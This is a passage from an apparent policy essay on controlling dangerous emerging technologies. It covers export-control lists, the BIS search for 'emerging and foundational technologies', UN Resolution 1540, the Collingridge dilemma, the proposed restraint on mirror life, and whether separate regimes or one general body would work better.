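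Lists also go out of date when they still cover products that have become ordinary. The 2026 update raised the threshold for rechargeable battery cells from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram, and for one common type of industrial laser from one to two kilowatts, presumably because ordinary products had reached the old limits. If such items stay listed, officials waste time on harmless sales.

National controls have weaknesses of their own. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls, while nearly 150 have weak oversight, so a buyer may be able to get the goods through another country. Countries that act alone may also use controls to gain advantages in trade. SIPRI describes how China restricted critical minerals in response to American measures, and how the United States treated its own controls as bargaining chips. Other governments have less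 reason to copy a control if they suspect its real purpose is commercial. In March 2025 the US Department of Commerce also reportedly limited its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings.

### America's search for emerging technologies

In 2018 the United States tried to identify dangerous technologies before they spread. The Export Control Reform Act required the government to find "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and to control their export. Officials had to consider how far other countries had developed each technology, whether a control would work, and how it would affect American research. They also had to ask the public for comments.

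The law did not define "emerging" or "foundational", or explain how the two differ. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began with 14 broad categories, among them AI, biotechnology, robotics and quantum technology. It took comments on emerging technologies until January 2019 and began collecting them on foundational technologies in August 2020.

A commission that advises Congress on China reviewed the results in a report called *Unfinished Business*. It criticised BIS for still having no list and for being unclear about its method, according to WorldECR's *Unfinished Business*. BIS had controlled some individual items by then, including software that helps computers analyse satellite images, but it lacked the systematic survey that Congress had asked for.

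In May 2022, BIS changed its approach and proposed controls on four marine toxins, as Torres Trade Law's *BIS's New Approach to Identifying "Emerging and Foundational Technologies"* (2022) reports. BIS now calls both emerging and foundational technologies "1758 technologies", after the section of the act. Its Emerging Technology Division assesses how mature each technology is and whether foreign suppliers already sell it.

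BIS had other work besides identifying new technologies. In 2020 it took over export controls on many firearms, and controls aimed at Russia and China were adding to its workload. GAO, the auditor that serves Congress, noted concern about how quickly the bureau could identify new technologies and whether it had enough resources. A body that covers many technologies always has this problem, because urgent cases take staff away from the search for new technologies.

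The attempt suggests that officials can write a control for four toxins much more easily than for "biotechnology". A broad category may contain thousands of harmless products and a few dangerous ones, and only specialists can tell them apart. The search also took several years and did not show that the officials could recognise a danger nobody else had noticed.

### One resolution for every state

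UN Security Council Resolution 1540 comes closest to a general rule. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, shortly after the discovery of A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network. Every state must outlaw attempts by private groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them, secure sensitive materials, and control its borders and exports. Because the Council acted under its power to bind all UN members, states did not have to negotiate or ratify a treaty.

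States have applied the resolution unevenly. Nearly all have sent at least one report on their laws, but a report does not show that anyone enforces the laws. Reviews by the Council's 1540 committee have found that more states have suitable laws on nuclear and chemical weapons than on biological ones. The resolution requires "appropriate" and "effective" measures without defining either term, so a country with one vague criminal law can claim to comply. Some governments also have more urgent uses for scarce inspectors and customs officers.

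The committee has a group of up to nine experts for more than 190 countries. It can match states that need help with others that offer it, but it does not punish states that do nothing. Its mandate runs until 2032.

The resolution therefore shows that a general rule can apply to every country quickly, but that a legal duty achieves little without people to carry it out. It also covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A new technology that could kill millions in some other way would need another resolution, which any of the Council's five permanent members could veto.

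### The Collingridge dilemma

Governments can easily change the course of a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, workers and customers depend on it and resist change. This problem is named after David Collingridge, a British scholar who wrote about it in 1980. For example, few people in 1900 could have predicted that cars would cause smog, and by the time scientists understood it, cities had grown up around driving.

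*Social Control of Technological Risks* divides this problem into whether people know enough about a risk and whether they have the means to act. The answers vary a good deal between technologies. If a new machine causes harm in a familiar way, such as by emitting a known pollutant, regulators can estimate its effects before the machine is widely used. In civil aviation, accidents are hard to predict, but a few expert organisations can build in several layers of protection.

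Scientific research is another favourable case. When biologists began combining DNA from different organisms in the 1970s, nobody could calculate the danger. The researchers were a small community and relied largely on public money, so they could pause while they assessed the risk, and they later resumed under stricter laboratory rules. The United States also suspended funding for experiments that might make certain viruses more transmissible, and lifted the suspension in 2017.

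According to the article, these outcomes may mean that the researchers judged the risk well, or that they gambled and were lucky. An early halt also leaves regulators with little new evidence, because it often stops the experiments that would show whether the danger is real.

Broad and poorly defined technologies are much harder to manage. The article's examples include synthetic biology, nanotechnology and AI, each of which includes many different activities. A rule that uses one of these names to define its scope tends to cover harmless work and miss dangerous work, much as BIS found with its 14 categories.

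### Mirror life

The proposal to ban mirror life tests whether people can act before a dangerous technology exists. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror bacterium could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules and might largely fail to notice it. Viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it either. It could then infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment. Some of the scientists had themselves worked towards making mirror cells. The group thought this would take at least another decade,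 and asked researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe.

Collingridge's dilemma seems weaker here than usual. Nobody has seen a mirror bacterium, but biologists know a lot about how immune systems recognise molecules, so they could reason about the danger in advance. The field is small and expensive, and no industry depends on it. Giving up whole mirror organisms would also mean losing little, because chemists can already make simple mirror molecules without them. Those molecules could be useful as drugs, since the body breaks them down slowly.

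The difficult decisions concern work that stops short of making a living cell. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image copy of the machinery cells use to build proteins, would let drug makers produce much longer mirror proteins. It would also be a large step towards a mirror bacterium. A rule against mirror ribosomes would give more protection but prevent useful research. If the rule covered only mirror bacteria, there would be less time to react. If drug companies came to depend on mirror ribosomes, the dilemma would return in its usual form.

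Existing treaties are poorly suited to controlling mirror bacteria. The Biological Weapons Convention bans making them as weapons but allows research with a peaceful purpose, and one of the main fears is an accident in a well-meaning laboratory. A ban based on purpose can cover weapons that nobody foresaw, but not accidents of this kind. A list of banned technologies would work better here, because "a living cell made of mirror-image molecules" is a clear description even before one exists.

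Scientists discussed possible limits on mirror organisms at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, but by the end of that year no treaty specifically prohibited these organisms. In November 2026, members of the biological convention were still debating what any new measures should cover. The Australia Group's lower threshold for DNA machines, which entered the EU's list that month, may help a little, because chemists can make mirror DNA on similar machines. But the threshold restricts exports, so it does not stop a laboratory from using a machine it already has.

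Restraint on mirror life therefore depends mostly on scientists and funders. They have acted unusually early, and low demand for mirror organisms makes success more likely. But such restraint can weaken quickly, as it did in geoengineering, where publications multiplied after one respected scientist broke a taboo. Restraint on mirror life will be harder to maintain once a laboratory can make a cell at reasonable cost.

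### Separate regimes or one general body

The best argument for separate regimes is that each can suit its technology. Nuclear inspectors weigh uranium, chemical inspectors take samples, and neither method would work for software. Separate groups can also have different members, which benefits the Australia Group. And a failure in one field need not end cooperation in the others.

That protection is weaker when the same countries belong to several groups, because they can carry a dispute from one group into the others. Russia has used its position to block additions in all three export control groups it belongs to.

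Separate regimes also leave gaps. If someone used AI to design a virus and a DNA synthesizer to build it, several bodies would each be responsible for some of the relevant rules, but none for the whole problem. The regimes' staffing also doesn't reflect any comparison of how dangerous chemical and biological weapons are. The OPCW has about 500 staff, while a unit of about four people supports the biological convention.

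The strongest argument for a general body is speed. If it already had inspectors, a budget and a procedure for adding technologies, governments would not have to start again each time. In the earlier backlog example, an average of three technologies were waiting because each control took 15 years to set up. If a general body could add each one in 20 months, as the OPCW did with Novichok, the average would fall from three to one third. This estimate is optimistic, because the OPCW was adding chemicals to a treaty that already banned their use as weapons, and an entirely new field would take longer.

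States have tried something similar on a small scale with the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework to which members can add a protocol for each new kind of weapon. They added one on blinding lasers in 1995 and one on unexploded munitions in 2003, but none since. Members decide by consensus. When that held up stricter rules on landmines and then on cluster bombs, the countries that wanted those rules wrote separate treaties.

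The same thing may happen with AI weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the convention's review conference failed to start treaty negotiations, after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Members agreed to work by consensus on an "instrument" and left its legal status open.

A general body could decide by majority vote instead of consensus. If a group of 42 needed two-thirds to agree, it would take 15 members to block a new entry, rather than one. But powerful states might refuse to join a body that could outvote them, or join and ignore its decisions. Part of the reason the EU can adopt lists unless someone objects is that its members have already accepted common laws and courts, which few other groups of countries have done.

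National governments already combine some of the work. Britain, for instance, keeps a single export control list, with code letters showing whether each entry came from the chemical convention or from one of the four groups. Separate groups of specialists agree on the entries, and one national system applies them. International bodies could do the same by sharing laboratories, data and a team that looks for new dangers, while leaving each control to its own members. A shared team would cost less than a world authority, and a veto in one group would not stop it from warning the others.

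To compare general bodies with separate regimes fairly, researchers would have to record when each dangerous technology first attracted a credible warning, when a rule took effect, and when most capable countries began to enforce it. The evidence would favor general bodies if they consistently reached all three points sooner without losing important members, and separate regimes if disputes usually stayed within one field and countries created new regimes about as quickly as they expanded old ones.

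Mirror life could provide an early comparison of ways to control a new technology. Governments might add it to an existing agreement, write a new one, or leave it to research funders, and countries may well choose differently. The most informative result would be which approaches produced a working rule before any laboratory could make a mirror cell.
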